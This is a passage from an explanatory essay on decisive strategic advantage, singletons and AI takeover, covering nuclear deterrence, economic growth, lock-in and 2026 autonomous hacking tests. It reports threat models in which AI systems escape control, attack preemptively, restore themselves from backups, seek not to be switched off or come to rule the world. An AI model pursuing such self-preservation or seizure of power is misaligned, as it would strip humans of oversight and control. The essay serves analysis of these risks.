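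He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough, if a project could keep it. One company might manage that if it did, say, 30% of the important research at the start of the takeoff. Secrecy may also become easier. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. The reader thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

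### The Spanish conquests

Kokotajlo also questioned whether size matters as much as Christiano supposed. He roughly estimated that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's population and income when he landed. Three years later, Cortés ruled the country. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Kokotajlo attributed these victories to modest advantages in technology and strategic experience.

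Critics answered that the main cause in the Americas was disease. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro, killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and set off a civil war. Within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas or Aztecs. One likely reason is that Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

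Kokotajlo replied that the Portuguese had no such help, and that the Spanish were vastly outnumbered even after the epidemics. He was willing to weaken his claim from a force conquering a region 10,000 times its size to one conquering a region 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos. But a society that loses 90% of its people probably loses much more than 90% of its strength, since its army and government may stop working altogether.

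The Spanish also had many local allies. In Grace's thread, Kokotajlo answered that an AI might have allies too. It could advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a takeover would pit machines against people. But the conquests are less useful for estimating the necessary lead, because local allies supplied much of the winning side's strength. They still show that population and income can be poor predictors of who wins.

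### Many copies, many owners

All of these comparisons treat the leader as a single actor, which an AI technology may not be. Grace imagines a widely distributed AI that gives nobody a decisive advantage because its copies do not act together on a common plan. If a developer sells its AI to thousands of companies and governments, each customer may adapt it to its own purposes. Grace observes that the developer's AI has then in some sense taken over the world, but the systems making the decisions work for much of society. Each customer's advantage depends on its share of the AI and what it can do with that share.

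Much therefore depends on whether the developer sells the technology or keeps it. Grace expects circumstances to make one choice obviously better. The inventor of writing, for example, might have seen hoarding it as a way to gain power, but probably should have shared it.

Countries may not act as single strategic units either. Forethought notes that even if American companies led in AI, they would compete to sell it abroad, and each sale would help other countries catch up. A bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to join the original 51.

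But ownership is an imperfect guide, because copies with different owners could still be one strategic unit if they shared a goal and could coordinate, or if the developer kept a hidden way to direct them. Bostrom notes that the parts of an AI system, unlike human employees, can have the same preferences as the whole.

### Looser and stricter definitions

An AI could do terrible damage without being able to rule the world. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* therefore proposes a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI might reach this threshold through one dangerous skill, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation.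 How skilled it would need to be depends on the world's defenses.

The lower threshold matters because an AI might not wait for a decisive advantage. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AI systems each expect a stronger one to appear soon. They attack, and people contain them only after catastrophic damage. A large lead could make a leader more patient, so keeping competitors close together reduces the danger of world domination but may increase the danger of a desperate attack.

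*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* replaces world domination with a more specific test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to advance. The reasoning is that in a slow takeoff no project may be far ahead, but an actor that could permanently halt everyone else would eventually dominate.

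This test is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires political will, but looser because it does not require the means to rule the world. A state would pass if it could disable every rival's AI program, even if it could not yet govern any of those rivals. It would need a lead only in the means of stopping AI development, which, according to the essay, is currently quite vulnerable to both physical and cyber attack.

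An agreement can also count as a decisive advantage under this test. The essay's example is an enforceable treaty that creates a joint international AI project and severely punishes countries that break away from it. The leaders of the participating countries would together hold the advantage, even if none had been ahead of the others when they signed.

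## Would a lead in AI give any state or company such an advantage?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which limit what a lead in AI could achieve. No state or company could dominate the world, however good its AI, while others could still devastate it in retaliation. A leader would have to remove their ability to retaliate, or become so powerful in other ways that that ability no longer mattered. Nobody has done either, so the evidence as of late 2026 comes from engineering arguments, economic models and tests of what AI systems can do.

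### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to defeat this capability. An attacker could destroy a rival's entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the command and control networks that leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defenses that stop the rival's retaliation. AI might help with all three, but Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that it would help enough to defeat a second-strike capability.

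Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. Radar barely works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for faint wakes. A defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose everything it hoped to gain.

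AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software could search them for signs of the trucks. This would shrink the area that an attacker had to bombard. The defender could enlarge it again with netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

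Nuclear command networks have many backups. The American network includes more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a counterattack if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out its leadership. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, though he finds its effect very hard to assess. It might at least delay a response while the attacker searched for more weapons to destroy.

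A missile defense would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, work out where perhaps hundreds of missiles were heading and hit them as they flew at 20 times the speed of sound. It would also have to ignore decoys that cost far less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

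The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Assuming that an AI has unlimited powers would decide the question in advance, so Fearon asks what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict the route of an attack if a general had chosen it by tossing a coin in private. He thinks it also could not reliably estimate the odds of a disarming strike, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time and nobody could rehearse them. Even with a perfect shield against missiles, a state could still smuggle a bomb into its rival's city or hide one on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses would not stop.

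Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more about the outcome may win. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy notes, but they have had little success forcing it to give way on anything it considers vital.

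### How certain would an attacker have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, includes a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *I* is ignored, the prize must be worth more than *D* when the chance of success is 50%, more than 11% of *D* when it is 90%, and more than 1% of *D* when it is 99%.

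An attacker with little to gain would therefore need to be almost certain of success, but a government that expected to win permanent control of the world might accept lower odds. The paper then assumes that the loser of a race to AGI would have no second strike because the winner would dominate it in every domain, an assumption Fearon disputes.

Strategists also disagree about *D*. Many academics think it would be pointless to destroy 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI that improved a first strike without perfecting it would still have some value.

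### The case for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. An attacker would have to keep its rival from launching on warning (before the first warheads land). It would also have to destroy every silo, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

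Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll of an attack from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to launch one.

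A longer essay by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the number of orbiting interceptors at about 100,000. It treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the most feasible kind of strike, because Russia and China then keep their missile trucks in garrisons and most nuclear-armed submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a counterstrike.

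The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would make the two prices equal.

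Even a tenfold reduction may be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research, development and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production and parts, where Pimpale also expects large savings. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may be worth only a few thousand.

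### Would AI progress outrun rivals' adaptation?

Everyone in this debate accepts that defenders have countermeasures. The main disagreement is over whether a leader's AI would advance faster than its rivals could adapt. Winter-Levy calls this the critical question and accepts that a very fast takeoff could create a dangerous period. But he expects armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a new technology than AI would take to invent it. Pimpale expects the leader, with its better research, to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next.

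*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how far adaptation could fall behind. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would have made a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, sensing would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

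Even after a scientific advance, someone has to build sensors and put them in the water, which takes time and is hard to hide. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm a rival, and he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. Unless that lead grew, China would have equally good AI long before the United States gained that ability. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that makes better use of intelligence the United States already collects, because other states might not notice the improvement.

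Much also depends on which rival the leader faces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which it can use well only if it has AI of its own. On this view, China would probably keep its deterrent. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its forces could become obsolete, or it could collapse under economic pressure as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

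The arguments by Fearon and by Lalwani and Winter-Levy are therefore more convincing for the United States and China, which are close competitors, while Pimpale's is more convincing for a state that cannot catch up. But a country that could disarm Russia but not China would still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

An AI system acting for itself might need a smaller lead than a government would. One reader of the online essay points out that an AI could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, and so might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. That would make *D* much smaller in the formula for a first strike.

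### Could one country outgrow the others?

A leader might try to avoid war by growing faster than everyone else. In Forethought's model of accelerating growth, a bloc pulls away only if it starts with more than half of world output. That is a high bar for a single country, and the United States produces about 25%. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. That figure follows if American output, rather than the American share, rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25:75 to 200:75. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

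This assumes that output will eventually double every couple of years or faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists expect no such acceleration. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. If the United States alone grew that much faster than everyone else for 20 years, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41%, still less than half.

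A country that wanted to outgrow the others might also have to give up much of its trade with them, and no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to learn to build the chipmaking machines it now gets from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but thinks a country might accept this because an economy that doubled every year or every week would soon recover.

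Forethought is most uncertain about whether others could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI might show workers in a German factory how to make better robots. Others could then study those robots in Germany. The US government could ban American companies from selling such help, but the companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors.

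A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay replies with Kokotajlo's point that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research would. This is a good point about secrets that stay inside a data center, but it is less persuasive about robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart, perhaps with the help of an AI only slightly worse than the leader's.

Forethought also considers resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more resources than the rest. But unless a moderate lead were enough to seize nearly all of these resources, they would only let an already dominant country stay dominant.

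A single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though Forethought calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". The company's government would have to allow it. Forethought notes that a small group could instead take over the government in a coup, use obedient AI systems to run it, and then block the exports that help other countries catch up. The group's advantage would then come from controlling a state as well as from the AI.

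Even an enormous economic lead does not disarm a nuclear state, as North Korea shows, but it could make disarming one affordable. If interceptors cost ten times as much as missiles, a country whose economy was more than ten times as large as its rival's could still outspend it. Economic growth might therefore produce a decisive advantage by paying for the military projects Pimpale describes, but the rival could see the projects coming for years and could still smuggle in a bomb.

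### What do the December 2026 hacking tests show?

AI has recently made rapid progress in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The institute had reviewed the network's design for security and planted no way in, so the models had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

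Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

The tests show that an AI system can repeatedly find its own way through a well-designed network, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so clumsy moves that would have alerted a security team had no consequences for the models. A setup error also gave them a head start. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the models, but this matters less because a state or company seeking an advantage could do the same with its own AI.

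Nuclear command networks would be much harder targets than a simulated company. Winter-Levy expects them to be among the best-protected networks a state has, with backups that run on different software or use no digital technology. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the target might mistake the test for the start of a war. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about the danger to businesses and public services than to a nuclear deterrent.

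Fearon describes a more serious possibility for conventional war. A state might use AI to remove every flaw from its own systems while disabling its rival's military communications and sensors, which could give it a great advantage for a time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar AI, neither could be sure its own equipment would work, and Fearon thinks this might make both more reluctant to attack.

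GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on this network, while a model one step ahead from the same company succeeded every time. A lead that looks modest on average could therefore be decisive for a particular task, at least until the follower releases its next model.

### How long do leads last?

Pimpale warns that the seven-month American lead over China could easily reverse, because China has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centers. Seven months is also a fairly small gap at recent rates of progress. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind could complete tasks a little over a third as long as those the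 leading model could.

The lag between the best models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is another rough measure of how long an ability stays exclusive. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in the institute's 2025 evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that the best models have made since February 2026.

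Followers stay close partly by learning from the leaders. Pimpale suspects that the main AI labs have similar abilities largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. Forethought says that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A competitor can also train a model on the outputs of any AI it can pay to use. A spy or hacker who stole a model's parameters could skip the training, so better hacking may help followers catch up as well as help the leader.

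Governments could slow this by treating AI research as a military secret, and Pimpale expects they might. But secrecy is expensive for a company that makes money by selling access to its models.

Commercial competition could also keep any one company from pulling ahead, unless AI markets are winner-take-all and the early leader gets nearly all the business. A RAND report calls this kind of self-reinforcing lead a "decisive economic advantage". Better AI leads to wider use, the leader reinvests the proceeds in still better AI, and the gap grows until followers have almost no hope of closing it.

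Today's leading labs have similar abilities, which suggests that no company has such an advantage. Forethought thinks competition among American AI companies might even leave their foreign customers with most of the gains. But both points concern a market in which developers sell their best systems, so they are weaker evidence about a company that automated its own research and kept the results to itself.

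### Could automated research turn a small lead into a large one?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a small lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research. The resulting feedback loop could continue for a long time because chip production and algorithms still have enormous room to improve. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and convert its lead into economic, industrial and eventually military dominance.

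Pimpale also expects such a loop but points to a limit known as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts become the bottleneck, and even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for experimental results. If experiments take 20% of a project's time, the project can finish at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

The hacking estimates offer some evidence of acceleration. The AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months three months later. According to Help Net Security, newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections. An intelligence explosion would keep shortening the doubling time, but so might a temporary increase in spending on computers or a better training method.

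Suppose that a leader automated its research seven months before its rival and then worked five times as fast. By the time the rival reached the same point, the leader would have made progress that would previously have taken 35 months. The gap in ability would be far larger than before, but the rival would still be only seven months behind. Seven months is too short to build the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's plan, unless AI sped up construction as much as research. An intelligence explosion would help the leader sooner with work that needs little new hardware, such as hacking and intelligence analysis, where rivals would also have the least warning.

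## What counts as a singleton, and how could one form and last?

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton. But a singleton could also form without a race or a winner, because the term describes only how the world is organized.

### The two powers

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able both to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control its domain. This excludes a world government that a revolt could overthrow, as well as a hermit who is safe in an impregnable fortress but has no control over the world outside.

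A singleton's domain has to include everyone who could interfere with it. Bostrom allows that the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton when a colony on Mars declared independence, even if the government's control of the Earth stayed the same.

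### From a world republic to a moral code

Four of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have an obvious ruler: a world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a "transcending upload". In the last, someone copies a human mind into a computer and enhances it until it is superintelligent, and it then takes over the world.

Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense.

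The other example is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor one another, for instance in trade. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders lose by staying out, so they join for selfish reasons. The code might eventually become universal without anyone imposing it.

Some singletons would therefore not look like governments. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. If its one rule was that nobody could build a rival machine, people could hold elections, run businesses and argue about taxes for generations without encountering the machine, and might discover it only when someone tried to challenge it. The machine would still need the ability to control taxes and territory, but it would not have to use that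 ability.

### What does the term exclude?

Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior by world society as a whole. Today's near-universal norms, such as the protection of diplomats, fall well short of that, because states that respect them still pursue conflicting aims. A stable balance between two blocs is not a singleton either. Critch's production web would also not qualify, however unstoppable it became, if its companies had no common direction.

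Shared values do not always lead to cooperation. Two rulers who each want power above all else share a value in one sense, but it gives them a reason to fight. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that selection may give many AI systems similar abilities and the same goal of not being switched off, which could leave them competing in a stalemate.

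Convergence is more likely to produce a singleton if everyone wants the same outcome for the world. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay on how an AI takeoff might end, assumes that agents with the same utility function (a ranking of possible outcomes) would coordinate well enough to count as one agent. Such agents might still fail to coordinate if they disagreed about the facts or could not verify one another's goals. Bostrom's example therefore requires a means of coordination as well as common values.

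Treaties show that whether an arrangement counts as a singleton is also a matter of degree. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes two countries that build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. Each could check the other's systems if researchers had learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. If such a treaty only banned a single weapon, the countries would remain two independent powers. If it covered the whole world, settled every question of armed force, taxes and borders, and could not be repealed, it would probably be a singleton. Bostrom does not specify how much control a treaty between these extremes would need to qualify.

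This vagueness matters little in his broad comparison of civilizations. It would matter more in drafting a law against singletons, because a strong enough arms control system might violate that law.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers this more likely than not. The hypothesis has no deadline, so no period without a singleton can refute it. It would also be true even if the singleton later fell apart.

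His first argument is historical. People have organized themselves into larger and larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and more recently they have added regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it will end in a single unit.

The political scientists Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) measured part of this trend in *More People and Yet Fewer States*. They report that the number of separate tribes and states fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred over 5,000 years, while the world's population grew from 10 million to 8 billion. A simple count gives a tiny state as much weight as an empire, so they also use an "effective number" of states. The usual formula squares each state's share of the total, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. If one state had half of the world's land and five others had a tenth each, the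 effective number would be 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

This number has fallen exponentially. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, another chapter of the same book, extrapolates the trend to a single world state around the year 3700 if the number is calculated from shares of land, and around 5000 if it is calculated from shares of population. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extrapolates the size of the largest state instead, which gives about 4400 for land and 5300 for population. Combining all four estimates gives about 4600.

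Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions", and there are good reasons to heed the warning. The estimates differ by 1,600 years. Any number that shrinks at a steady rate will reach one on paper, whether or not the causes of the decline persist. The largest empires grew in three phases that followed increases in the speed of messages, but a message can already cross the world in a fraction of a second, so faster messages can do little more to help states grow. The number of states has also risen over the past hundred years. The United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

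Bostrom's other reasons for expecting a singleton depend less on history. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI could all make a large territory easier to govern. A breakthrough could also put one group far ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this change as a shift from anarchy to hierarchy among states.

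People might also choose to create a singleton. Bostrom expects support for one to grow if global problems become more pressing and only a singleton can solve them. A catastrophe could speed this up. The two world wars, for example, led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But if a singleton looked more dangerous than the problems it would solve, people might resist it, and Bostrom accepts that they might succeed.

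### What could keep several powers in place?

Some technologies hinder a singleton. Bostrom's example is cryptography, which could hide more of people's lives and business from a central authority as both move online. This would mainly affect singletons that rely on strong central control. A singleton based on a self-enforcing moral code would be less affected, although its followers would still have to be able to recognize cheats.

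Competition among AI systems might also persist. Wu points out that turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals can use the delay to build enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time than building enough to dominate. If a self-improving AI turned out to be simple to build, individuals might build one in secret, and a leader cannot disable projects it doesn't know about. *Paths to singleton* adds that a secretive leader might still earn the most by renting out its AI, which rivals could then use to build their own.

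These are good reasons to doubt that one AI would quickly take over. They are weaker objections to Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about what happens eventually, because Wu claims only that competition could last for a significant time.

*Paths to singleton* also gives a long-run argument for Bostrom's view. A world of several powers can become a singleton, but a singleton would have the motive and the means to stop any equal from arising. If singletons never ended, even a small chance of one forming each century would add up. A constant 1% chance per century would come to about 87% over 20,000 years.

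That calculation assumes that a world of several powers can always change, which may be wrong. MacAskill describes a world in which defending territory is so much easier than attacking it that nobody can conquer anyone else. Castles and trenches gave defenders only temporary advantages, because attackers eventually found new weapons. But if defense still had the advantage once people had invented nearly everything possible, the balance could last indefinitely. If a permanent balance also had a 1% chance of arising each century, it and a singleton would be equally likely to come first.

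Settling space could produce such a balance, since star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever claimed one first might keep it forever. MacAskill thinks settlement might begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

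A singleton that had already formed on Earth could try to settle all these systems itself. But its orders would take thousands of years to reach many of them, so it would have to send settlers, human or machine, whose loyalty it could guarantee in advance.

### How could AI make a regime last?

Past regimes could not guarantee loyalty for even one lifetime. Rulers died, their successors wanted different things, officials and soldiers rebelled, and foreign powers or new technologies destabilized the regimes that survived. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could preserve a regime's goals.

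MacAskill calls a feature of the world locked in at a given time if people were previously quite uncertain how it would turn out in the long run and are much less uncertain afterwards. Riedel's earlier definition tied lock-in more closely to singletons. According to the essay *what is lock in*, Riedel's 2021 definition was that values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change.

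The later definition separates lock-in from singletons. A country could lock in its own constitution without ruling anyone else, if it could keep its share of world power. A singleton might lock in very little, since a world republic could rewrite its laws after each election and a dictator could choose to step down.

MacAskill illustrates the method with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building robots that would not do the same. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places to protect it against destruction. If the working versions change as they learn, the dominant power can load the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the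 ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

This arrangement addresses several causes of collapse at once. The original AGI preserves the founders' goals after they die, and there is no succession struggle because the same enforcer stays in office. A ruler who didn't want to hand power to a constitution could rule through copies of himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A later regime might even design its citizens to approve of it, and so would not need to watch them.

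A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years but uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each stage had a 5% chance of failing, the regime would have about a 51% chance of completing 13 stages, by which time it would have lasted about 82,000 years. This calculation assumes that each period could secure one twice as long, which no past regime has managed for long.

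### What could still end it?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such permanence is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that being able to live forever doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that any one power would take over, since he is skeptical that a single AI could suddenly surpass everyone else.

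Checking against a stored original partly answers the comparison with firms and nations, which have nothing similar to consult. But unchanged software often stops working because the world around it has changed. An AGI from the 2030s might be unable to apply its constitution sensibly to disputes in the year 3000 about kinds of people or property that its makers never imagined. Updating the original to handle these disputes would bring back the drift that the original was supposed to prevent. A regime that controlled the whole world could reduce this problem by preventing social and technological change.

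Copying also creates a weakness. An army of identical minds has no dissenters, but every copy has the same flaws. Backups in a hundred cities protect against a bomb, but they do not help if the original misunderstood the constitution or if someone finds an input that makes every copy malfunction.

Some threats may be beyond any agency's power to prevent. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog essay, defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate every possible agency, no matter what that agency did. The main candidates are ways the universe might end. It might run down until no information processing is possible, tear itself apart as it expands, or collapse. The vacuum of space might also shift to a lower-energy state, in a bubble that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If any of these is going to happen, no agency can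 prevent every threat to its existence, so none can have the first of Bostrom's powers.

This objection is correct if "threats" is read literally, and no singleton could then exist. The simplest repair is to read "threats" as challenges from other agents. The essay's own definition makes this easy, because no agent can bring about a universal inevitable threat. On this reading, a singleton that no rival could overthrow would remain one until the universe destroyed it.

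Hanson expects any civilization that dominated the Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilizations long before then, in roughly a billion years. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton would stop being one once those civilizations came within reach, unless it could prevent them from threatening it.

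## Can any of the three exist without the others?

The most familiar account of an AI takeover combines a prepotent AI, a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay, describes a race to build the first self-improving AGI. The winner's AGI improves so quickly that it cripples rivals only slightly behind, and the world is then "at the whim of this AI". If people couldn't stop the AGI either, one system would meet all three definitions.

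Many other futures would contain only one or two of the three. The table gives a case for each of the eight combinations. Any finished singleton can defeat its challengers, so where there is a singleton, the second column shows whether a single actor had a decisive advantage before the singleton formed. "Definitions" in the last column marks a conclusion that follows from the meaning of the terms rather than from a published scenario.

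| Prepotent AI | Decisive advantage | Singleton | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Several states and companies have strong AI, but they check one another and people can shut the systems down | Definitions |
| Yes | No | No | A production web of competing automated companies | Published story |
| No | Yes | No | An AI could conquer a divided humanity but not a united one | Definitions |
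| No | No | Yes | All states form a world republic by treaty | Published example; the lack of a prior advantage follows from the definitions |
| Yes | Yes | No | An AI that nobody can stop is able to take over but has not done so | Definitions; probably short-lived |
| Yes | No | Yes | Competing AI systems that people cannot stop come to share values and act together | Definitions; doubtful |
| No | Yes | Yes | A dictator rules the world with obedient AI | Definitions |
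| Yes | Yes | Yes | An AI escapes control, defeats its rivals and rules the world | Published scenario |

An AI that nobody could stop and that could defeat every rival would already be close to a singleton. It would fall short only while states still made their own decisions and the AI would have to fight to overrule them. This situation might not last long, unless the AI had a goal that didn't require ruling people, such as leaving for another star system.

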